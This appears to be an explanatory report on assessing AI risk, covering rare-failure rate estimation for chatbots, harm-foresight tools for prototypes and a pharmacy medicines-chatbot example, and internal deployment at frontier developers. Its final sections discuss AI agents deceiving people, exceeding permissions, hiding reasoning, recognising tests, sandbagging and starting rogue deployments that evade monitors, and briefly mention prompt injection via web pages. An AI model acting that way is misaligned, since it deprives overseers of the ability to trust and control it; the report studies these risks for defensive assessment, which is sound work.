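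| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users | People, at 1 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

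These conversations are also hard to detect. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

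The table shows how many people may be in a situation where a bad answer could be dangerous, but not how many got one. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory responses in suicide and self-harm conversations by 65 per cent, but it gave no rate before or after. It also reported that the updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9 per cent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad response each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures and says that the error rates do not represent average use.

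### Looking for failures on purpose

Deliberately difficult tests are still worthwhile, because nearly all randomly sampled conversations would be easy ones. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems, using over 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still had trouble with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

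An adversarial search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. When a search does find a failure, it proves that the failure is possible, but the failure may depend on such an odd combination of words that no real user would ever type it.

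Targeted tests can give a rate if the developer knows how common the targeted situation is. Suppose 0.1 per cent of patients' questions concern methotrexate, and the chain worries only about wrong doses of it. If 300 tests on randomly chosen methotrexate questions find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for such questions is 1 per cent. Multiplying by 0.1 per cent gives a bound of 1 in 100,000 for all questions, which would otherwise take 300,000 random tests. However, this bound doesn't cover failures involving other medicines, and it is too low if methotrexate questions are more common than the chain thinks.

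### Replaying real conversations

Developers with a product already in use can test a new model on past conversations with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes the method. Researchers take a past conversation with identifying details removed, keep the first part, and have the new model write the next reply. They look for bad behaviour in many such replies and estimate how often users will encounter it. Because the inputs are ordinary conversations, the model is less likely to recognise a test and behave differently.

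OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in this way and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. It used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, who may differ from other users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers finalised their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before they looked at data from its actual use. A secondhand summary in gmagazine gives the method's average error as a factor of 1.75.

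This method largely solves the problem of unrealistic tests, but the rule of three still applies. If a developer used all 1.3 million conversations to test one model and found no failures of a certain kind, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 430,000. At a billion messages a day, that would allow up to about 2,300 failures a day. Researchers also have to recognise failures in the replies, and an automated judge may miss a subtle dosing error every time.

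A replayed conversation also contains the old model's replies, and the new model writes only the next one. A new model that tends to lead people astray gradually over many turns might therefore look safer than it is.

The pharmacy chain couldn't use this method before its first trial because it would have no conversations to replay. Outside testers have a similar problem because developers usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. gmagazine reports that the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, which would still be accurate enough to tell a 1-in-1,000 problem from a 1-in-100,000 one.

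### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests can provide information about failures even when none occurs. Each test question has some probability of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A question with a 1-in-10,000 probability will almost certainly get a good answer if asked once, but it is 100,000 times as likely to get a bad one as a question with a 1-in-a-billion probability.

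For a specific bad answer, the researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. For a broader kind of failure, they ask the same question many times and count. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the share S of questions scoring above ψ often follows a simple pattern at the top end:

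ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten scores. To forecast the riskiest question among n, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose the riskiest of every 100 questions to the medicines chatbot has a 1-in-10^6 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of every 1,000 has a 1-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the points stay on the line, it will fall by another third each time the number of questions rises tenfold. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then have about a 1-in-460 chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. The chain could make this forecast from 1,000 questions even if it had never seen a dangerous answer.

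Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would produce such instructions. Overall, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figure was 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

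However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Such large ratios are less alarming because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers repeatedly sampled whole answers and correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

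The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Predicting one day of the public chatbot's use from 1,000 tests would require a 10,000-fold extrapolation. The test and deployment questions also came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why such forecasts go wrong. Some of the error is noise from a limited sample, and some comes from fitting a straight line to a curved pattern. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of question that the test set lacks. For example, the line for the medicines chatbot might fit questions from typical patients very well but give no information about patients on dialysis, for whom an ordinary dose may be too high.

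They applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the simulated deployment had only eight times as many messages as the sample.

One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training the model directly to be safer did. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.3 in the median case. The approach is promising, but a developer would have to retrain its model, and someone would have to check that the improvement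 holds for kinds of questions absent from the training.

### Making rare failures easier to count

Other recent methods measure the rate of a known failure with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

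Reichherzer and colleagues take the difference between a model before and after safety training and amplify it in the reverse direction, which makes the suppressed failure common again. They measure the failure rate under these conditions and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they found by direct counting. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

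A failure may take a form that the altered model doesn't produce. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gave the example of a model that insults people. If the alteration makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, the extrapolation will miss "buffoon", even if the original model uses it more often than "numbskull". Reichherzer and colleagues also found that on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms, the altered model did not always reproduce them all.

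In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Their method still uses the model's internal signals to identify these answers. A pharmacy chain that rents a model over the internet would normally have no access to those signals, so it would have to rely on the developer for such estimates of rare failures.

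### Where the multiplication misleads

An overall failure rate can hide who bears the risk. Suppose the chatbot fails once in 100,000 questions, but every failure occurs among the 0.1 per cent of questions about methotrexate. The failure rate for those questions is then 1 in 100. A patient who takes methotrexate and asks about it once a week has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer within a year, while people who never ask about it have none. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only one about methotrexate on average, so it would probably miss these failures.

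The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If the chain's 1,000 questions are 20 trivial variations on each of 50 questions, and the variations always succeed or fail together, the chain has only 50 independent tests and the upper bound is 6 per cent. But a developer can't assume that rewordings are equivalent, because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

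Failures in real use can be correlated too. Pharmacists usually make different mistakes at different times, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everybody who asks about a newly approved medicine. If failures were independent, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause about 100 bad answers on most days, rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. A faulty update that caused 10,000 bad answers on one day in every 100, and none on the other days, would have the same long-run average. Tests on any of the 99 good days would give no warning, so the chain would need live monitoring and a way to restore the previous version.

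The count also depends on what the developer treats as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure rate under three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Under the broadest definition, a garbled answer and an answer recommending a fatal dose each add one to the total. Failures that could kill therefore need a separate count as well as a separate limit, and they may justify most of the testing even if they are a tiny share of the total.

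A small total number of failures does not mean that each person is safer. Someone who asks one question a day has about a 0.4 per cent chance of encountering a 1-in-100,000 failure within a year, if failures are spread evenly. That chance is the same whether the chatbot has 2,000 users or 100 million, so a patient in the pilot faces the same risk as a member of the public who asks similar questions.

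## Assessing prototypes

A developer can count failures only if its system is stable enough to test. The five colleagues trying the medicines chatbot may rewrite its instructions every day, so 300 correct answers on Monday are weak evidence about Wednesday's version. An assessor therefore has to rely mostly on what the team intends to build, whom it could affect, what has gone wrong with similar systems, where the data come from and whether the idea is worth pursuing.

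### Imagining uses and the people they affect

Many people who build prototypes don't think about harm unless something leads them to. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into an application. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. The sample is small, but the reasons people gave are plausible. One engineer found it hard to envision harms because "you don't really know how your tool could be used", and used compliance checklists only when forced to.

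Farsight is a tool that works inside the software in which people write prompts. It shows news reports about AI failures related to the prompt. A language model suggests ways people might use the application, who would be affected by each use, and how they might be harmed. Farsight sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, and users can edit or delete any suggestion.

Starting with uses tends to reveal different harms from starting with technical faults. A team that asks how the medicines chatbot might fail will soon think of a wrong dose. If it asks who might use the chatbot, it may think of a woman who asks on behalf of her father and doesn't know he has kidney disease. Even if the chatbot correctly gives her the standard dose, that dose could harm him.

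Wang and colleagues later tested Farsight with other employees. Before using it, most participants began by looking for technical faults. Afterwards, more of them began by considering how an application might be used, and more considered people who would never use it themselves. For example, Farsight suggested that a personnel department might use a toxic-language detector to screen job applicants. One participant then realised that the detector might wrongly reject more people from under-represented groups and so undermine the company's efforts to hire them. Other suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using an AI maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found even these useful for prompting ideas, while others thought them a waste of time.

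### Learning from similar incidents

A prototype has no track record, and the closest substitute is past incidents involving other systems. Deciding which incidents are relevant is difficult because two systems may share a technology but have different users and safeguards, while systems in unrelated industries may fail in the same way.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that finds past incidents relevant to a product, using records of 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. The tool describes each product and incident by eight attributes, including the technology, the industry and the type of user, and ranks incidents by how well their attributes and written descriptions match the product's. For a digital wallet that stores people's receipts, it recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A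 simpler method that compared only the descriptions chose a dispute about the training data of an image generator, which was much less relevant to the wallet.

OpenAI's GPT-4o model chose RiskLens's recommendation over the simpler method's in 212 of 246 comparisons. However, the researchers had trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the test partly measures how well the tool learned GPT-4o's preferences. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent.

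The researchers also asked 21 graduate students and researchers to make a plan for assessing a product, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and their own confidence. The study had no control group and only the participants rated the plans, so they may have preferred their second attempt whether or not RiskLens improved it. One participant said that the incidents made a rating feel "more defensible", which helps when justifying the rating to others but doesn't make it more accurate.

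The participants' objections to the recommendations may be more valuable. They pointed out that an incident might not apply if the new product already had a relevant safeguard, operated under different laws or had users' consent. Tang and colleagues suggest that assessors ask which circumstances made the original failure possible, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent a similar outcome. Assessors can do this without special software, and may learn something even from an incident that doesn't apply.

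### Data sources and whether to build at all

A team can often find privacy problems in a plan before it has collected any data. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for people who are not privacy experts. They first describe a product and its possible uses, work out what capabilities the AI would need, and list the data this would require. They then look for privacy risks, using a list of 12 types.

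The medicines chatbot can answer general questions using only the leaflets that come with medicines. To warn a patient about interactions, it needs a list of everything else the patient takes, which could reveal to anyone who obtained it that the patient has HIV or depression. The team might leave interactions out of the prototype, or have testers type in invented lists.

The team should also ask whether it should be building a chatbot at all. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for product managers and designers. Its first questions are whether the problem itself is ethical and whether AI is a viable solution. Later questions cover the data, the choice of model and the measures of success.

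An idea is easier to reject when there are others to choose from. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) recommends that teams compare several AI concepts before committing to one, weighing ethical concerns together with whether people want the product, whether the team can build it and whether it makes commercial sense. An assessor who sees only one proposal has to approve it, amend it or discard the work colleagues have put into it. If the pharmacy chain has three rough ideas for helping people understand their medicines, it can drop the most dangerous one and develop one of the others.

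### One hour with the medicines chatbot

Suppose the chatbot's developer, a pharmacist and an employee who handles customer complaints meet for an hour before the five colleagues get access.

They spend the first ten minutes on what the prototype is and what it can access. It uses a language model rented from another company to answer questions based on public leaflets, and has no connection to patient records. The pharmacist asks where the questions go. The developer checks and finds that the other company keeps them for 30 days, so the group decides that testers must not enter anything about a real patient.

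The group spends the next 20 minutes listing uses, people and harms. Each person writes a list alone before they ask a language model for more suggestions. A participant in the *PRIVY* study did the same to avoid being biased by the model's ideas. The developer's list is mostly about the chatbot inventing facts. The pharmacist thinks of methotrexate and of parents working out a child's dose. The complaints handler thinks of customers who will argue with staff because the chatbot told them something different. The language model adds people who ask how much of a medicine would kill them.

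They then spend ten minutes on past incidents and ten on alternatives. The pharmacist suggests a search tool that shows the relevant passage of a leaflet word for word. It couldn't invent a dose, but patients might misread the passage or find the wrong one. The developer agrees to build a rough version of each. In the last ten minutes, they agree on limits and on what would require another meeting.

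The output is a one-page record. The assessment is invented, but the three incidents in it are among those that Tang and colleagues describe.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the prototype for? | To learn whether a chatbot can explain medicine leaflets accurately and clearly |
| What can it reach? | Public leaflets and a rented language model. No patient records, internet search or prescribing system |
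| Who could be harmed now? | The five testers and their families, if anyone acts on an answer |
| Who could be harmed later? | Patients and carers, especially people on high-risk medicines, children, people with limited English and people at risk of suicide; also staff who have to correct the chatbot |
| What is the worst plausible harm? | A patient dies after following a wrong dose, such as daily methotrexate |
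| Which past incidents apply? | Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge: applies, because nobody checks our answers before users see them. Character AI exposed private conversations: would apply if we stored real ones. An insurer's AI reportedly denied care that patients needed: doesn't apply, because our chatbot makes no decisions about care |
| What don't we know? | The error rate, how patients phrase questions and whether they check the answers |
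| What are the alternatives? | A search tool that quotes leaflets; a chatbot that refuses all questions about doses |
| Decision | Continue for six weeks with five named testers and invented questions. Build the search tool too and compare them. Nobody acts on an answer |
| When do we meet again? | Before a sixth person gets access, anyone uses real patient data, the chatbot connects to another system or staff use it with customers |
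| Who is responsible? | The developer, by name |

The group identifies the worst harm and the conditions under which it could happen. It doesn't give the harms numerical scores because it has almost no evidence about how likely they are. The hour-long assessment leads the group to change what testers may type, add a safer design to the comparison and limit who can be hurt until more is known, but it can't establish whether the chatbot is safe for patients.

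### Do the tools help people find more harms?

In three small experiments, people found more risks or described them better with the researchers' tools than with simpler aids. In the largest, Wang and colleagues evaluated Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to assess a toxic-language detector with one of three aids, and another ten minutes to list the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

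| Aid used in the middle task | Participants | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, without the interactive diagram | 14 | +3.00 |
| A written guide based on existing methods | 14 | −0.14 |

Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since the people with the written guide practiced just as much. The researchers suspect that the guide tired some of them out. The simpler version of Farsight did at least as well as the full one on this measure, so a few well-chosen examples may provide much of the benefit. But participants did the final task right after using the tool, and they weren't tested again later to see whether the effect lasted.

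The additional harms were not rated as more likely or more severe on average. These ratings are hard to interpret, though, because the seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. If people with experience in responsible AI differ this much, a team that multiplies its own likelihood and impact scores for a prototype will get a number that depends largely on who did the scoring.

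Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 people from industry in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers drafted plans for AI systems, and the other 12 participants looked for choices that could cause harm. They found an average of 5.6 with the full version of AI LEGO, compared with 1.9 using Google Docs and an existing guide to harms. The full version also uses a language model to imitate the concerns of people the system might affect. Two of the authors, who didn't know which tool participants had used to find each harm, rated those found with AI LEGO as 15 per cent more likely to occur, but no more severe.

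The experiment on Privy has the best independent check on quality. Its 24 participants worked in industry but were not privacy experts. They had 25 minutes to identify three privacy risks in a proposed product and 15 minutes to suggest remedies. Half used a written template, and half used a version in which a language model offered suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each participant had used.

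On a scale from 1 to 6, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at an average of 5.09 with the language model and 4.06 with the template. Their average ratings for how well the remedies addressed the risks were lower, at 4.37 and 3.35. Participants thought they had dealt effectively with 56 of the 72 risks. No participants worked without the procedure, so the experiment shows the value of the language model's suggestions but not of the procedure as a whole.

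The participants may also be unusually willing to think about harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that motivated people are more likely to volunteer for studies of responsible-AI tools, and that earlier studies had not controlled for this. An engineer who thinks the subject is irrelevant might learn more from such a tool because they know less at the start, or might stop using it almost immediately.

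### Were the harms real, and did the design change?

The number of harms on a list is a poor measure of an assessment. A list with one entry, "patients may take methotrexate every day", would be more useful to the chatbot's developer than a list of ten entries about awkward phrasing. Many studies also judge a tool by whether people like it. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), for example, describes a set of 24 cards that pair values with possible harms. Thirty designers completed a survey about the toolkit and 12 gave interviews. They found it clear and valuable. Those opinions matter, because people won't use a tool they dislike, but they don't show that the cards prevent harm.

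Researchers could test foresight more directly by measuring how often people predict the failure that actually happened. Wu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from real AI incidents and removed the names, so they knew what had gone wrong in each case. However, they reported how many harms people listed and how likely and severe these seemed, not how often people predicted the actual failure. Incident databases would still limit a study that measured this, because they contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

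There is some evidence that these exercises change people's minds. After using Privy, 10 of the 24 participants saw either more risks or fewer benefits in the product they had assessed. One participant in the Farsight evaluation said they would reconsider whether the application was worth developing. But the experiments were single sessions with products the researchers had chosen, so participants had no design of their own to change and no deadline to meet.

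The person who finds a risk at work may not be able to do much about it. One participant in Lee, Yang and colleagues' study said that leadership would decide whether to act on a risk or release the feature anyway. Another said that developers wouldn't show risk reports to leadership, for fear of getting in trouble for what they had missed. The pharmacy chain could reduce this problem by treating a long list of risks as a sign of good work and letting the developer stop the project without anyone's approval.

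### Early research projects and start-ups

Older studies of real projects show that a general risk assessment can suit an early project badly. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) combined questions from five risk frameworks into a bank of 293 and used it to assess eight early projects at an Australian research organisation. They interviewed each team for about an hour and a half in January and February 2023. Asking every question would have left about 18 seconds for each, so the bank has three levels of detail and lets assessors choose. The interviews identified high risks to privacy, reliability and transparency in some projects. But participants said that some questions didn't suit their project's stage, and they asked for questions sorted by stage of development.

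Start-ups have additional reasons to postpone an assessment. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) is based on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American companies. Some hoped to build their ethical values into their products later but had made little progress. Others had already designed their models to work equally well for different demographic groups.

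The interviews were mainly about pressure from investors, customers and regulators, and they show how this pressure can distort the evidence an assessor sees. One entrepreneur said that people wanted an accuracy figure of at least 90 per cent and didn't think about what it measured. If necessary, the company could raise the figure by counting an answer as correct when it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another entrepreneur had used more varied data to make a model work in more settings, but its results then looked worse than those of competitors with easier data. An assessor should therefore ask how a start-up calculated the performance figures in its presentation.

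These interviews took place before the current generation of AI products, when a start-up was more likely to train its own model. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers who work with generative AI, though not specifically at start-ups. About 80 per cent said they had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice. The most demanding practices were the least common; 25.4 per cent had audited a generative AI tool, and 14.2 per cent had deliberately tried to make one misbehave.

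### The case for a light assessment

Most of what a team could write about a prototype will soon be out of date, and many prototypes never become products. Suppose the pharmacy chain tries 20 ideas in a year and develops two of them further. If a full assessment takes three people a week, assessing all 20 would take about 2,250 hours, which is more than one employee works in a year. Holding a one-hour meeting of three people for each idea, then fully assessing only the two it develops, would take about 285 hours. The chain could use the time saved to test the two products that patients will use.

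A longer assessment may also be less effective. Some Farsight users felt anxious or overwhelmed by harms they did not know how to prevent. One warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might neglect more useful work. Wang and colleagues compare this to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms because most require no action. A short list of harms that leads to design changes is probably more useful than a long list that nobody reads again.

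The Collingridge dilemma is another reason for a light assessment. While the design is still easy to change, the team doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk of fatal doses to decide that the first version should refuse questions about doses.

### When a prototype is already exposed

Although all of this assumes that a prototype can't affect anyone outside the team, one with real data, tools or internet access can, even if it is a week old and has one user.

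A prototype can put people at risk even without a connection to the live prescribing system. If the developer tests the chatbot on 5,000 real customer conversations, those customers' data could leak even though none of them has used it. With internet access, the chatbot might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send private information to whoever wrote them. Experiments with unreleased frontier models can create the same risks.

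Tools for imagining harms can easily miss what a prototype can change. Farsight bases its warnings on the wording of the prompt, so it would give the same prompt the same warning whether or not the application could write to a prescribing system. None of RiskLens's eight original attributes directly records what a system can change. The assessor has to ask separately whether the prototype holds information about real people, whether it can change anything outside itself and whether it can communicate over the internet.

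If the answer to any of these is yes, the team can often remove the access instead of doing a longer assessment. It can use invented patients, a copy of the prescribing system that has no link to the real one, and saved web pages in place of live ones. But invented data may hide the problems that matter most. The model for infants' kidney scans in Toronto failed because of a difference in file formats, which a team using invented images would probably have missed. The chatbot will eventually need questions from real patients, and the chain should do a fuller assessment before it connects them, even if the chatbot still has only five users.

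## Assessing internal experiments and internal use

A team can often make a risky prototype safe by cutting it off from real data, live systems and the internet. Companies that develop the most advanced AI models can't easily do this with the models their own staff use, because that access makes the models useful. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, can't repair a company's code unless it can read and change that code. An assessor has to judge what the agent could do with this access, even if only 20 people use the agent.

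### Why a model with few users can carry high risk

Developers normally use their best models internally before anyone else gets them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. This period has probably shortened since then. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic then released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The gap between internal and public models could widen if developers, to avoid helping competitors, start holding back models that speed up their research.

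Staff may also work with fewer safeguards. Public chatbots refuse many harmful requests, and filters block some of the harmful answers they still give. But developers make "helpful-only" versions for research, which are meant to comply with any request. Researchers use these to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but an employee could also use them for help with building a weapon.

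*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal systems may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. No customer would get such permissions. If an agent with 20 users corrupts the data or code that the company uses to train its next model, the damage could reach everyone who later uses that model.

Developers have good reasons to trust staff with more access than the public gets. They know who their staff are, can record what they do and can withdraw their access at once. These controls reduce the risk that users will misuse the model, but do much less to reduce the risk that the model will take harmful actions on its own. A malicious employee also starts with far better access than a stranger.

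### Internal and external deployment compared

Kwon and Casper compare the two kinds of deployment on six dimensions.

| Dimension | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, limits on use | Fewer safeguards, sometimes helpful-only models, and tools for running code or starting training runs |
| Access | Logged use through a fixed interface with few permissions | Staff can change the system's instructions and tools; systems may direct other systems with little human oversight |
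| Applications | Services for customers, with little access to the developer's sensitive data | AI research, business strategy, analysis of detailed user data |
| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors notice problems | Regulators learn mostly what the developer tells them |
| Boundaries | Distinct versions, which customers expect to be stable | Frequent changes, copies and new connections to other systems |
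| Accountability | Public criticism often leads to improvements | No outside pressure |

The comparison rests on reasoning and a few public examples, and each column describes an extreme. A lot of internal use is routine, such as staff summarising meetings with a model that anyone can buy. A company that sells coding agents gives its customers some of the powers in the right-hand column, though over the customers' own code.

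Of the rows in the table, visibility and boundaries probably cover the problems that give assessors the most trouble. When a product is faulty, users outside the company complain, and its version number shows which system the tests covered. An internal agent may have no outside users, and each version may be replaced within days.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose a method for assessing internal use that covers two threats: an AI model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and a malicious insider, such as an employee working for a foreign government. Either could sabotage AI research, use a model to cause a catastrophe, or steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

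For each threat, the assessor asks about means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to cause the harm, including the ability to cause it covertly. Motive is an inclination to cause it. Opportunity is a chance to cause it undetected, given the permissions and safeguards in place. The table shows the main evidence for each.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
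| Misbehaving AI | Scores on difficult research and programming tests; the share of the company's real engineering tasks it can do; its ability to recognise tests or hide its reasoning | Its behaviour when it appears to be unobserved; cheating in training; signs of deception in its internal activity; incidents in daily use | Its tasks and permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; the share of known bad actions that monitors catch, and their false alarms; attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards |
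| Malicious insider | How much the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; breaches of security rules; how the company deals with worrying behaviour | The number of people with each kind of access, including access to helpful-only versions; logging; joint approval of sensitive actions; defences against coercion |

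Deliberate harm requires all three factors, so strong evidence against any one of them would in principle be enough, but Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three because each kind can fail. Evidence that a model lacks the means goes out of date as models improve. Safeguards that limit opportunity may have unknown weaknesses, so testers should attack them regularly. The researchers expect motive to matter most in the long run, because capable and widely used models will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is hard to measure, since a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

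The factors are not independent. A model capable enough to do serious harm may also be capable enough to underperform deliberately in tests or conceal its intentions. An assessor who put the chance of each factor at 1 in 10 and multiplied them to get 1 in 1,000 would probably underestimate the risk.

The assessor uses the evidence to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. This comparison keeps the task manageable, but it could let a dangerous internal model through if the public ones were just as dangerous. The safety case should also include the strongest arguments against its conclusion.

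A system would need a safety case if it posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released, for example because it was more capable or had fewer safeguards. If a later change or a serious unforeseen incident undermined the safety case, the developer would have 14 days to update it. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up.

Delaney and colleagues count adding a single tool as a minor change. That seems too lenient for a tool like the medicines chatbot's connection to the live prescribing system.

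### How this differs from a product assessment

An assessment of the public medicines chatbot would include little of this evidence. The pharmacy chain would mainly want to know how often patients get wrong answers and how badly those answers could hurt them. The number of users is much less useful for judging the risk of an internal agent. Suppose an agent has 20 users and makes 50,000 changes a week to a company's code. The assessor needs to know the most damage a single change could do, whether anyone would notice, and whether the company could undo it.

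If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a thousand clean results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Developers can partly avoid this problem with control evaluations, in which testers give a model a harmful goal and check whether the safeguards stop it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model would choose that goal by itself, but it does depend on the model trying as hard as a real saboteur would.

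The method leaves out honest mistakes, such as faulty code that an agent writes because a task is too difficult. These are likely to be much more common than sabotage. A developer also needs to estimate how often they happen, and can do so in much the same way as for a product.

### METR's assessment of four developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, organised its first assessment of internal use around the same three factors. This is not independent support for the method, because Delaney and colleagues took the factors from METR's unpublished work. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company,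 let the companies decide which confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

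The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information about how the companies used their agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

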